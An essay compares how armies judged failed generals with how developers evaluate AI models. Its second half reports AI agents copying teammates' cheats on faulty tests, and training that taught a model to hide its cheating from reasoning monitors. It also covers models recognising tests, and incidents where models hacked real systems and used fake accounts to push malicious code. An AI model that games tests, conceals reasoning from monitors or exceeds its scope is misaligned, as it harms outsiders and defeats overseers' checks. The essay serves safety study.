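Businesses provide larger samples. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue, in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), studied sales workers at 131 American firms. The best sellers were more likely to become managers. Among those promoted, someone who had sold twice as much beforehand improved their team's sales by about 7.5 per cent less. Mediocre sellers, like the corps commanders who had missed the First World War, needed other strengths to win promotion, so this does not show that selling well makes someone a bad manager. But if the firms had been choosing purely for managerial ability, the best sellers they promoted should have managed at least as well as the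 others. Benson, Li and Shue conclude that the firms gave sales too much weight, perhaps deliberately, because the hope of promotion makes people sell harder. An army that rewards bold division commanders with a corps could likewise be accepting worse corps commanders in order to encourage boldness in its divisions.

### Doing what they had been taught

Edward Beach blamed training when he remarked that the early submarine captains were "what they had been trained to be". If he was right, officers from the same schools should make the same mistakes at the same time, whatever their characters.

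In Sinai in 1973, Israeli doctrine was to carry the war onto enemy territory as fast as possible, which had worked in 1967. Adan later wrote that "we were prisoners of our own doctrine". Gonen and Sharon both wanted to cross the canal on 8 October. Elazar, the most cautious of them, let himself be persuaded that morning, and that evening he told reporters that Israel would soon break the Arabs' bones. Tank units had also learned in earlier fighting to rush to any strongpoint in trouble, and Egyptian infantry with missiles repeatedly ambushed them as they did so in the first two days of the war.

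This makes Gonen look less unusual, but it does not clear him. Adan shared the doctrine but still meant to keep his brigades away from the canal until he knew more. Similarly, training explains the submarine captains' caution on their first patrols, but not McGregor's caution in 1943.

### When the organisation fails

In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), Eliot Cohen and John Gooch object to explaining defeats by one commander's faults, whether the historian judges his conduct or, like Dixon, analyses his psychology. A modern general works through thousands of other people. Cohen and Gooch therefore list the tasks that had to go right and ask who was responsible for each at every level of command. They trace most disasters to an organisation's failure to learn, anticipate or adapt.

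Cohen and Gooch's example of a failure to learn is the US Navy's response to the German submarines that sank hundreds of ships off the American coast in 1942. Many writers blame Admiral Ernest King, the navy's commander, for being slow to organise convoys. Cohen and Gooch think the larger problem was that the navy had no organisation to collect intelligence on submarines, work out tactics and direct the ships and aircraft hunting them. The British had one, and American officers had seen it. King created one in May 1943. The navy's improvement cannot have come from replacing King, because he kept his job, but it may have come partly from the additional escorts and aircraft he had by then.

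Frederick Stopford was the obvious man to blame for the failure at Suvla Bay, Gallipoli, in August 1915. He was sixty-one, had never commanded troops in battle, and got his corps largely because seniority rules excluded the younger men his superior, Ian Hamilton, had asked for. His troops landed against a small Turkish force, then stayed near the beaches while Turkish reinforcements arrived. Hamilton removed him after nine days. Cohen and Gooch do not defend Stopford, but they point out that Hamilton's orders were vague and that commanders at several levels failed to react when the plan went wrong.

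By the same method, more than one person was to blame for 8 October 1973. Elazar was at a cabinet meeting that morning, and Gonen's requests reached him through an assistant at headquarters at least five times in an hour. Elazar approved a canal crossing without speaking to Gonen directly. *The Effect of Venomous Relationships and Problematic Orders*, a chapter on the opening of the war, describes shoddy staff work at both headquarters and confusion between Elazar and Gonen over how many brigades should have been on the canal.

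This approach is risky because any large organisation, even a victorious one, looks disorderly when a historian examines it closely. Blame for Kasserine was also shared, but Fredendall still made the defeat worse. Cohen and Gooch are most persuasive when they show another organisation doing the same task properly, as the British were in 1942.

### Luck and blame

Gonen maintained that the inquiry had made him a scapegoat, and his claim had some support. The committee also recommended the removal of Elazar and four intelligence officers, but not of Moshe Dayan, the defence minister. JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report* describes an outcry in the Israeli press over the committee's failure to weigh the responsibility of politicians. Elazar had not treated his generals equally either. On 9 October Sharon attacked against the spirit of his orders and lost about fifty tanks without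 gaining ground. Elazar was furious, but Sharon was a gifted commander with friends in the opposition party, and he kept his division.

None of this makes Gonen's decisions on 8 October good ones. A man can be a scapegoat and also have done badly.

A superior who wants to judge a commander fairly has limited evidence. The result of a battle depends on chance, the enemy and the general, and the witnesses have their own interests. *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates* (Wagstaff, 2017) analyses this problem with game theory. After Kasserine, Eisenhower asked Fredendall's juniors about him, and after Salerno he heard from both seniors and juniors. In Wagstaff's model, asking only the juniors gives clear information about their commander but very little about them. Asking both gives some information about everyone, but they can contradict each other or agree on a story, so the superior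 learns less from each answer.

Severe punishment can make a battle's outcome worse evidence of a general's judgement. In *Rulers and Generals*, another formal model, a ruler judges generals by how their battles turn out. If removal means severe punishment, a general may decide whether to attack based on what will look best to the ruler, and ignore what he knows about his chances.

### Telling the explanations apart

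The five explanations lead to different expectations about what happens next.

| Main cause | The same man in another command | The same unit under a new commander |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Fails again in much the same way | Improves if the new man has a different character |
| Promotion too high | Does well if he returns to a lower level | Improves under someone proven at that level |
| Training | Does better once he has learned | Repeats the mistakes if the new man has the same habits |
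| Organisation | Depends on the headquarters around him | Changes little until the organisation does |
| Chance | Gets an ordinary result | Improves, as it would have under the old commander |

Good examples of failed commanders who got a second command are hard to find. Terry Allen led another division well after losing his command in Sicily, but The Washington Times (2012), reviewing Ricks's *The Generals*, attributes his removal to his soldiers' rowdiness out of combat, so his later success proves little about generals who lose battles. Armies also tend to give second chances to people they think were not really to blame. Gonen might have been the ideal test, because the defence minister offered him a field command, but according to JTA's *Gonen Resigns from the Army*, he refused it because accepting would have meant agreeing that he was unfit for anything higher.

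Units that change commanders are more common. The American 90th Division fought badly in Normandy in June 1944, and a commentary from CNAS (2012), a Washington research institute, says it improved radically after its commanders were dismissed. But the first replacement, Eugene Landrum, lasted about six weeks and achieved little. The improvement came under his successor, Raymond McLain, who arrived at the end of July, just as the American army was breaking out of the hedgerow country that had made attacks so bloody. McLain was probably the better general, but he also had an easier campaign.

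The British 51st Highland Division fought well in North Africa and Sicily under Douglas Wimberley, but poorly in Normandy under Charles Bullen-Smith, who replaced him in August 1943. Bernard Montgomery removed Bullen-Smith in late July 1944. *Command and Combat Effectiveness*, from The Dupuy Institute, reports that Anthony King of Warwick University considers the commander the critical factor. King thinks that a commander has to define the mission, manage it and motivate people to carry it out, and that Bullen-Smith failed at all three. However, two other veteran divisions from the Mediterranean, the 7th Armoured and the 50th, also disappointed their superiors in Normandy. Exhaustion, or tactics learned in the desert, may have affected all three divisions.

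The Israeli front recovered within a week of Bar-Lev's arrival, but the reserves had also arrived by then. On 14 October the Egyptians made a costly attack that took their tanks beyond the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles, and Gonen might have won that battle too.

Berlin's later corps commanders, many of whom had already led a division in battle, had a better record than the earlier ones. This favours Grant's view that a general should fight his way up, though Hood and Gonen had done that and still failed.

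Dixon's explanation has the weakest support of the five, because nobody has shown that failed generals differed in character from successful ones. Promotion beyond a proven level accounts well for Gonen's failure and fairly well for Hood's. Training accounts for mistakes that whole groups of officers made at once, as the British did in December 1899. The organisation or bad luck contributed in nearly every case, so it is hard to say how much either explains in any one case.

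### Why almost any replacement looks good

Thomas Ricks thinks Marshall's removal of commanders produced better generals. The New York Journal of Books review of *The Generals* objects that he assumes this without proving it. Stories of units that recovered under a new commander cannot prove it either, because extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing has changed (regression to the mean).

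When the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was teaching flight instructors in the Israeli air force, they told him that praise did not work. Cadets they praised for an excellent manoeuvre usually did worse next time, while cadets they shouted at usually did better. Kahneman realised that this would have happened even if the instructors had said nothing, because an unusually good or bad manoeuvre is partly luck, and the luck seldom repeats.

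Suppose a division's performance in any month depends half on lasting factors, such as its commander and the quality of its troops, and half on luck. One month it performs two standard deviations below average. On average, half of that shortfall was bad luck, so the next month the division should be only one standard deviation below average, even under the same general. If the army has replaced him, his successor will seem to have caused the improvement.

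Luck becomes a much less likely explanation if the division averages two standard deviations below normal over four consecutive months, and its expected result for the fifth month is then still 1.6 below. Bullen-Smith had about seven weeks in Normandy, so the evidence against him was better than the evidence against Dawley after eleven days at Salerno. But an army that waits four months to be sure a general is bad will lose many soldiers in the meantime.

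In 2004 the economist Edward Lazear pointed out that if firms promote people after unusually good results, those people will tend to do worse afterwards, even if the new job is no harder. Some officers who seemed to have risen beyond their ability may simply have been promoted after a lucky battle.

Comparing units that changed their commander with units that had done just as badly and kept theirs can help show whether the change itself made a difference. Bas ter Weel made this comparison for managers in Dutch professional football in a 2011 study. Teams usually improved after sacking their manager, but teams that had a similar slump and kept theirs recovered about as well.

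### What the records of two wars show

In *Leadership and Military Effectiveness* (2018), Dan Reiter and Wagstaff studied American and German divisions in North Africa, the Mediterranean and western Europe between 1941 and 1945. They matched each division's performance with its commander's later career. According to Wagstaff, they found strong evidence that generals whose divisions did badly lost their commands sooner, and that divisions improved after an army replaced a general for cause. Attending a military academy did not protect generals from losing command. This is the best support so far for Ricks's view, provided the divisions improved more than they would have through regression to the mean.

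For his dissertation, Wagstaff did similar work on the Korean War of 1950–53. His data cover nine American divisions and 49 commanders over 307 division-months (a division-month is one division's record for one month). He measured performance by dividing the number of missing soldiers whom the army later declared dead by the number it confirmed as killed in action. A high ratio indicates poor performance, on the theory that troops who flee in disorder leave their dead behind. The ratio averaged 0.12.

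The measure works in some battles. The 24th Division's ratio rose to 0.045, about three times its usual level, when Chinese forces broke through on the Ch'ongch'on River in late 1950. But the 7th Division's ratio for the fighting around the Chosin Reservoir that winter was 0.006, better than its usual 0.019, although the Chinese destroyed one of its regimental task forces there.

Wagstaff reports that ties to Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces until April 1951, protected weak generals. While MacArthur was in charge, commanders with a tie to him were almost certain to escape demotion, however their divisions performed. After President Truman dismissed MacArthur, the same tie made demotion far more likely. Wagstaff measures these effects with hazard ratios, which compare the risk of demotion in two groups; a ratio of 1 means no difference. His ratio for a MacArthur tie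 is about 0.00000000000000007 during MacArthur's command and about 500 trillion after it.

Numbers like these are a sign that a statistical model has too few cases. Wagstaff counts only six demotions in the war. He leaves out Laurence Keiser, who lost command of the 2nd Division after the defeat on the Ch'ongch'on, officially because of illness. Five commanders had a tie to MacArthur, but judging by the dates of their commands, only John Church seems to have led a division while MacArthur was in charge. Church lost that command in January 1951, but Wagstaff records the reason as poor health, so it does not count as a demotion. The only one of the five on Wagstaff's list of demotions is James Fry, who had served under MacArthur in the Philippines as a young officer and left his division to run the army's career management office.

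Wagstaff's account of Edward Almond is more convincing. Almond led X Corps while remaining MacArthur's chief of staff. He stayed in command after the disaster at Chosin, and Wagstaff argues that other generals were afraid to move against him. A few weeks later, a commander without such a tie to MacArthur lost his post after a retreat from Seoul that the troops had handled better than the one at Chosin. Matthew Ridgway, who succeeded MacArthur, removed at least one general who had served under him in the previous war.

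Wagstaff also tested whether removing a division commander improved the division's results the following month. He compared divisions that lost their commander first with all other divisions, and then only with those that had also done badly but kept theirs. The second comparison allows for regression to the mean.

| Compared with | Period | Division-months | Change in ratio after a removal | Standard error |
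|---|---|---|---|---|
| All divisions | Under MacArthur | 54 | 0.01 worse | 0.01 |
| All divisions | After MacArthur | 197 | 0.21 better | 0.19 |
| Other poor performers | Under MacArthur | 8 | 0.14 worse | 0.06 |
| Other poor performers | After MacArthur | 38 | 0.06 better | 0.20 |

Wagstaff takes the figure of 0.14 as a sign that politics led MacArthur's army to remove the wrong people, but that figure rests on eight division-months and two dismissals. For the period after MacArthur, removing a commander seems to bring a large improvement compared with all divisions. Most of it disappears when the comparison is limited to divisions that had done equally badly, as it would if the gain were mostly regression to the mean. But the standard errors are so large that the true effect of a removal could have been a substantial improvement, a substantial decline or nothing.

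## Does good behaviour in tests tell us how an AI system will act when the stakes are real?

Wagstaff could compare the army's verdicts on its generals with what their divisions had done in battle. A company about to release an AI model has no such record, and most of its evidence comes from evaluations. Companies increasingly deploy models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little human direction.

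A model can do well in evaluations and badly in deployment because the tests left out something important. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it later encounters. Training may also have rewarded a habit that scores well in tests but does harm elsewhere. Or the model may recognise that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result.

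Distribution shift and badly chosen rewards both have close parallels among commanders, but a parallel for evaluation awareness is harder to find. Fredendall faced a distribution shift when he met the Germans after beating reluctant French troops at Oran. Badly chosen rewards in exercises taught submarine captains to stay deep when they should have been looking for ships.

### Honest alone, dishonest in a team

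*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that a test can leave out something important. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the code tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the bad test.

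When agents running the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent broke that rule. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read a shared record of one another's earlier work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the record showed only honest work. The rule was the same throughout, and nobody retrained the model.

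A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Even with no cheat in view, gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate was 44 per cent here and 7 per cent in the first experiment. One sentence in the instructions can make that much difference. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A tester who happened to leave it out would have thought the model much more honest than a tester who included it.

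Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that a teammate's cheat also shows them how to pass a test that correct code always fails. An agent can learn the method even from a rejected cheat. Warnings worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2.

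It is less clear whether the habit lasts. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no cheat. But the rate was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread to 30 per cent on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

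One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, stayed honest throughout, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. This good result may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

These experiments were also tests, so 94 per cent is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in real work. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments do show that examining a model on its own can miss most of what it will do among other agents. Fort Leavenworth's written problems had a similar weakness, since students solved them without a frightened staff or a quarrelsome ally. Testers who know that other agents affect a model's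 behaviour can include them in the next test, but Vaid had to think of that condition before he could test it.

### A penalty on the wrong thing

In October 2026 Google published a safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, along with an introduction, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google had discovered that in some training it had accidentally included the model's written reasoning, the notes a model writes while working out an answer, when applying a penalty for taking shortcuts. To estimate the effect, Google examined a small training run that was not part of any product.

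Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of its cheats that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If those signs track the true number of cheats, the model cheated 126 times at the end for every 100 times at the start. It didn't mention about 11 of the first 100 cheats in its reasoning, or about 46 of the later 126, so the number it did mention fell slightly, from about 89 to 80. Someone who read its reasoning would have thought it had become slightly more honest when it was actually cheating more.

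This was one small run, and the model might have talked less about cheating for some other reason. But when Google did a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty the likely cause. Baker and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in an earlier experiment, which Vaid describes. They trained agents against a monitor that checked their reasoning for signs of cheating, and under strong pressure the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they meant to.

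Google responds by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, which keeps one source of evidence reliable but may not be enough. Vaid also cites Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that penalising only a model's final actions can still lead it to conceal cheating, and that the concealed cheating carries over to new tasks.

The submarine commander at Manila who threatened to relieve any captain whose periscope was sighted made much the same mistake. His captains became good at staying unseen. In both cases the marks improved, but the performance they were supposed to measure did not. The captains, however, could explain what they had learned and why, and some dropped the habit within a patrol or two. A developer who finds a bad habit in an AI system has to work out what caused it, often from the system's own reasoning, which the penalty has made less reliable.

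### When a model recognises a test

Officers also tried to impress examiners, as submarine crews did when they took extra care with a rare live torpedo. A sensible superior could allow for this because everyone knew when they were in an exercise, but a tester often can't tell whether an AI model has detected that it is being tested.

An officer's superiors also went on judging him in war, so if he worked hard to impress them in Louisiana, he had the same reason to do so in Normandy. A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is checking may have no reason to behave well in deployment. And most of the commanders who failed had not been hiding anything. Before Kasserine, nobody had put Fredendall under enough strain to find out how he would behave, and he probably didn't know himself.

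A model that deliberately behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave is more like a disloyal officer than one who fails in war. Winfield Scott was right about Lee's ability, but he could not have told from Lee's record which side Lee would choose in 1861. This parallel is also incomplete, because most of the officers who joined the Confederacy resigned openly.

There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers trained a simple detector, called a linear probe, on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt at random, the probe at each model's best layer ranked the test prompt as more test-like over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This suggests that the models' internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is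 a test, but a model does not necessarily act on that information. The probe may also be responding partly to differences of style between the two kinds of prompt.

Developers can count how often a model remarks in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test, and they report such measurements in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), that model made about 30 per cent more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more refusals and new ways of phrasing them, and thought the model's reasoning about tests had changed less. Outside researchers can't always make this count. *Propensity Inference* (2026) had to leave out models whose full reasoning the researchers could not consistently read.

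Since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, Anthropic also examines the model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator with tools for reading that state reviewed each transcript of an automated behaviour audit. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, with 6 or more meaning that the awareness connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

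The other 57 per cent may also be weak evidence of how the model would act in an emergency. In the tests of Mythos Preview, the clear cases of test awareness came mainly from the most extreme scenarios. If the same is true of Mythos 5.2, the transcripts least affected by awareness are also the ones that least resemble an emergency.

cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no idea of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. Anthropic's published principles for Claude do not forbid it to notice a test. They ask it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is in one. If it did, awareness would do no harm, however common it was. Measuring only how often awareness occurs cannot settle whether a model meets that standard.

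Researchers can try to answer this question by changing whether a model believes it is being tested and observing its behaviour, which no army could do with a general. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several such studies, with differing results. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered the internal signal for being in a test and found that safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on open-weight reasoning models and found small effects at most. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but this is a correlation, and the same situations may make both the test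 and the right answer obvious.

Whether a model's awareness of being tested matters seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so someone has to measure its effect for each new model. Testers can't just discount good results by a standard amount. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside firm that decided it could not measure the effect, and declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

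### Simulations that turned out to be real

A model may also behave worse because it thinks it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tasks for measuring evaluation awareness, warns that a model may do harmful things in a simulation because it has worked out that they have no consequences. An evaluator would then overestimate how dangerous the model is.

In 2026 some of those actions did have consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

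Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had written to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, meaning goals the AI's developers did not intend. Mowshowitz (2026) includes the complaint in a summary of the dispute, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and says that Anthropic later walked the letter back. As with a defeated general, the question is whether the fault lay in character or in the situation. The false briefing excuses much of the behaviour, since a human security tester given the same briefing might have attacked the same machines. But a careful tester might also have noticed that the machines were real and stopped.

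An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is harder to excuse in this way because the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. They asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

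XenoSpectrum notes that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Either training had made the newer models safer, or they had recognised the test. The good results fit both explanations equally well, even though the two lead to opposite conclusions about how far to trust the newer models.

There is much less systematic evidence about how models behave in ordinary use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, plots known incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user wanted. The collection shows what can happen, but like the count of generals Joffre dismissed, it gives no failure rate, because nobody has counted the comparable tasks that went well.

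### METR's review of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026 Anthropic had raised the estimate to "low", explaining that the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

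Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour across many situations. It gives four reasons: the company's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. The report rates each reason on its own as making hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

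Adding up weaker pieces of evidence is reasonable if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. In 1942 Marshall, McNair and Clark all recommended Fredendall, but Clark had been McNair's deputy, and much of what the three knew about Fredendall came from the same exercises. Two of Anthropic's four reasons, the experience with earlier models and the new tests, could be too reassuring if models recognise evaluations more often than the company can detect. Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations, along with the chance that behaviour will change suddenly as models get bigger.

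Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

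Trusting an AI system because it isn't capable enough to do great harm is like trusting an officer with a company because he can't lose a war with it. This is a good reason, but it stops applying as he is promoted. Each new model is more capable than the last, so the same evidence about its motives will justify less confidence in it.

The reviewers also had little evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. Their task resembled assessing an efficiency report written by an officer's own commander, which is roughly what one of Marshall's staff had in mind when he proposed evaluating the raters. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced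 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was starting to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, so later reviews should have better evidence.

### Can anyone rehearse the dangerous case?

Many developers expect to close these gaps by making tests more realistic and varied and by releasing models gradually. OpenAI has long called its version of gradual release "iterative deployment". A company releases a model that can do limited harm, watches what goes wrong, and applies what it learns to the next one. Each model should then meet few situations very different from those its predecessors handled. Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models for the same reason.

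The submarine force of 1942 improved in much this way, by sending captains to sea, replacing those who failed and fixing the torpedoes. The incidents of 2026 also partly support the idea. They did real harm on a small scale, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk, and the UK institute stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that good behaviour in tests does not tell us how an AI system will act when the stakes are real. All testing has to take place before a system is able to kill everyone or take control, they say, and the methods then have to work on the first attempt once a system is able to. They compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repair. An AI system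 is harder to test in one respect, because it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a probe cannot do.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes the same difficulty but is less pessimistic. In *Giving AIs Safe Motivations* (2025), he separates safe inputs, where a model could not successfully go rogue, from dangerous ones, where it could. A developer can observe behaviour only on the safe inputs but needs good reason to expect the same behaviour on the dangerous ones, with no room for mistakes. Carlsmith says a developer should first get good behaviour on safe inputs, then make sure the model is not faking it to mislead its testers. After that, the developer faces the ordinary scientific problem of predicting how behaviour carries over to new situations, which researchers can study in great depth on safe inputs.

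Neither side thinks a dangerous situation can be reproduced exactly, but they disagree about how closely the last safe situation resembles the first dangerous one. If models gradually gain the ability to do serious harm, and badly motivated ones attempt some harm at every stage, gradual deployment should produce many warnings. It will produce few if abilities increase suddenly, or if a model waits until it is likely to succeed.

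The history of commanders gives some support to each side. Burnside and Hooker failed at the last step of promotion, and Eisenhower drew the wrong conclusion from Oran, a small deployment in real conditions. But the later corps commanders Berlin studied had a better record, which suggests that gradual promotion helps. None of these men was trying to deceive his examiners about what he would do with an army, so we can learn little from them about a model that is trying to deceive its examiners. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends heavily on that possibility.

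### How a model differs from an officer

The US Army could hold manoeuvres in Louisiana only once or twice before it went to war, whereas an AI developer can run the same test thousands of times and base it on records of real use. This makes some failures much easier to rule out. If a model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand attempted 3,000 separate tasks, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without a failure (0.999 to the power of 3,000). A model that does complete them all therefore probably has a lower failure rate than that.

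That calculation is valid only if the tasks are like those the model will meet later. Anthropic's first search for break-ins found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. At the UK institute, nine of 43 runs affected outsiders. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the tests involved different models, tasks and definitions of an incident. But using the first rate to forecast the second would have given a figure thousands of times too low.

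A developer can also review past events far more thoroughly than an army can. McNair had to rely on umpires' reports and his own memory. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

Researchers can build a faulty model on purpose to see whether a test detects the fault. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a model that produces a recognisable marker when it treats a prompt as a test, so researchers can check their detectors against a known answer. The army had no comparable way to check whether assessments at Leavenworth would reveal a general's hidden incompetence.

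Many reasons for commanders' failures don't apply to a model. It doesn't get tired, as Callaghan did in Porpoise, or develop high blood pressure, and it has no pension or reputation to protect. But training can produce some of the same behaviour as concern for a career. The model in Google's training run had no job to lose, and it still learned to write less about its shortcuts.

The number of copies matters more. Suppose each of the thirty-four corps commanders had an independent 15 per cent chance of failing. The army should then expect about five failures, which is how many it had, and the other twenty-nine commanders could carry on the war. Now suppose one model holds all thirty-four posts and has a 15 per cent chance of a flaw that makes it fail in battle. The average is still about five failures, but the army will get either none or thirty-four. Real copies would meet different situations,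 so they would not all fail at once, but they would still share the weakness, and an enemy who found it in one corps could use it against the rest. Vaid's teams suggest that copies may also encourage one another.

This also has an advantage, because a developer that finds a way to fix a flaw can apply the fix to every copy at once, whereas the submarine force had to persuade its captains one by one to come up to periscope depth.

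Discovering a failure only helps if people can still correct it. Armies could recover from misjudging commanders because they could usually replace them. Lincoln replaced several in Virginia and still won the war. Developers might likewise be able to shut down an AI system that failed on a similar scale and train another. But they could not do so if its first serious failure gave it control of the computers they needed.
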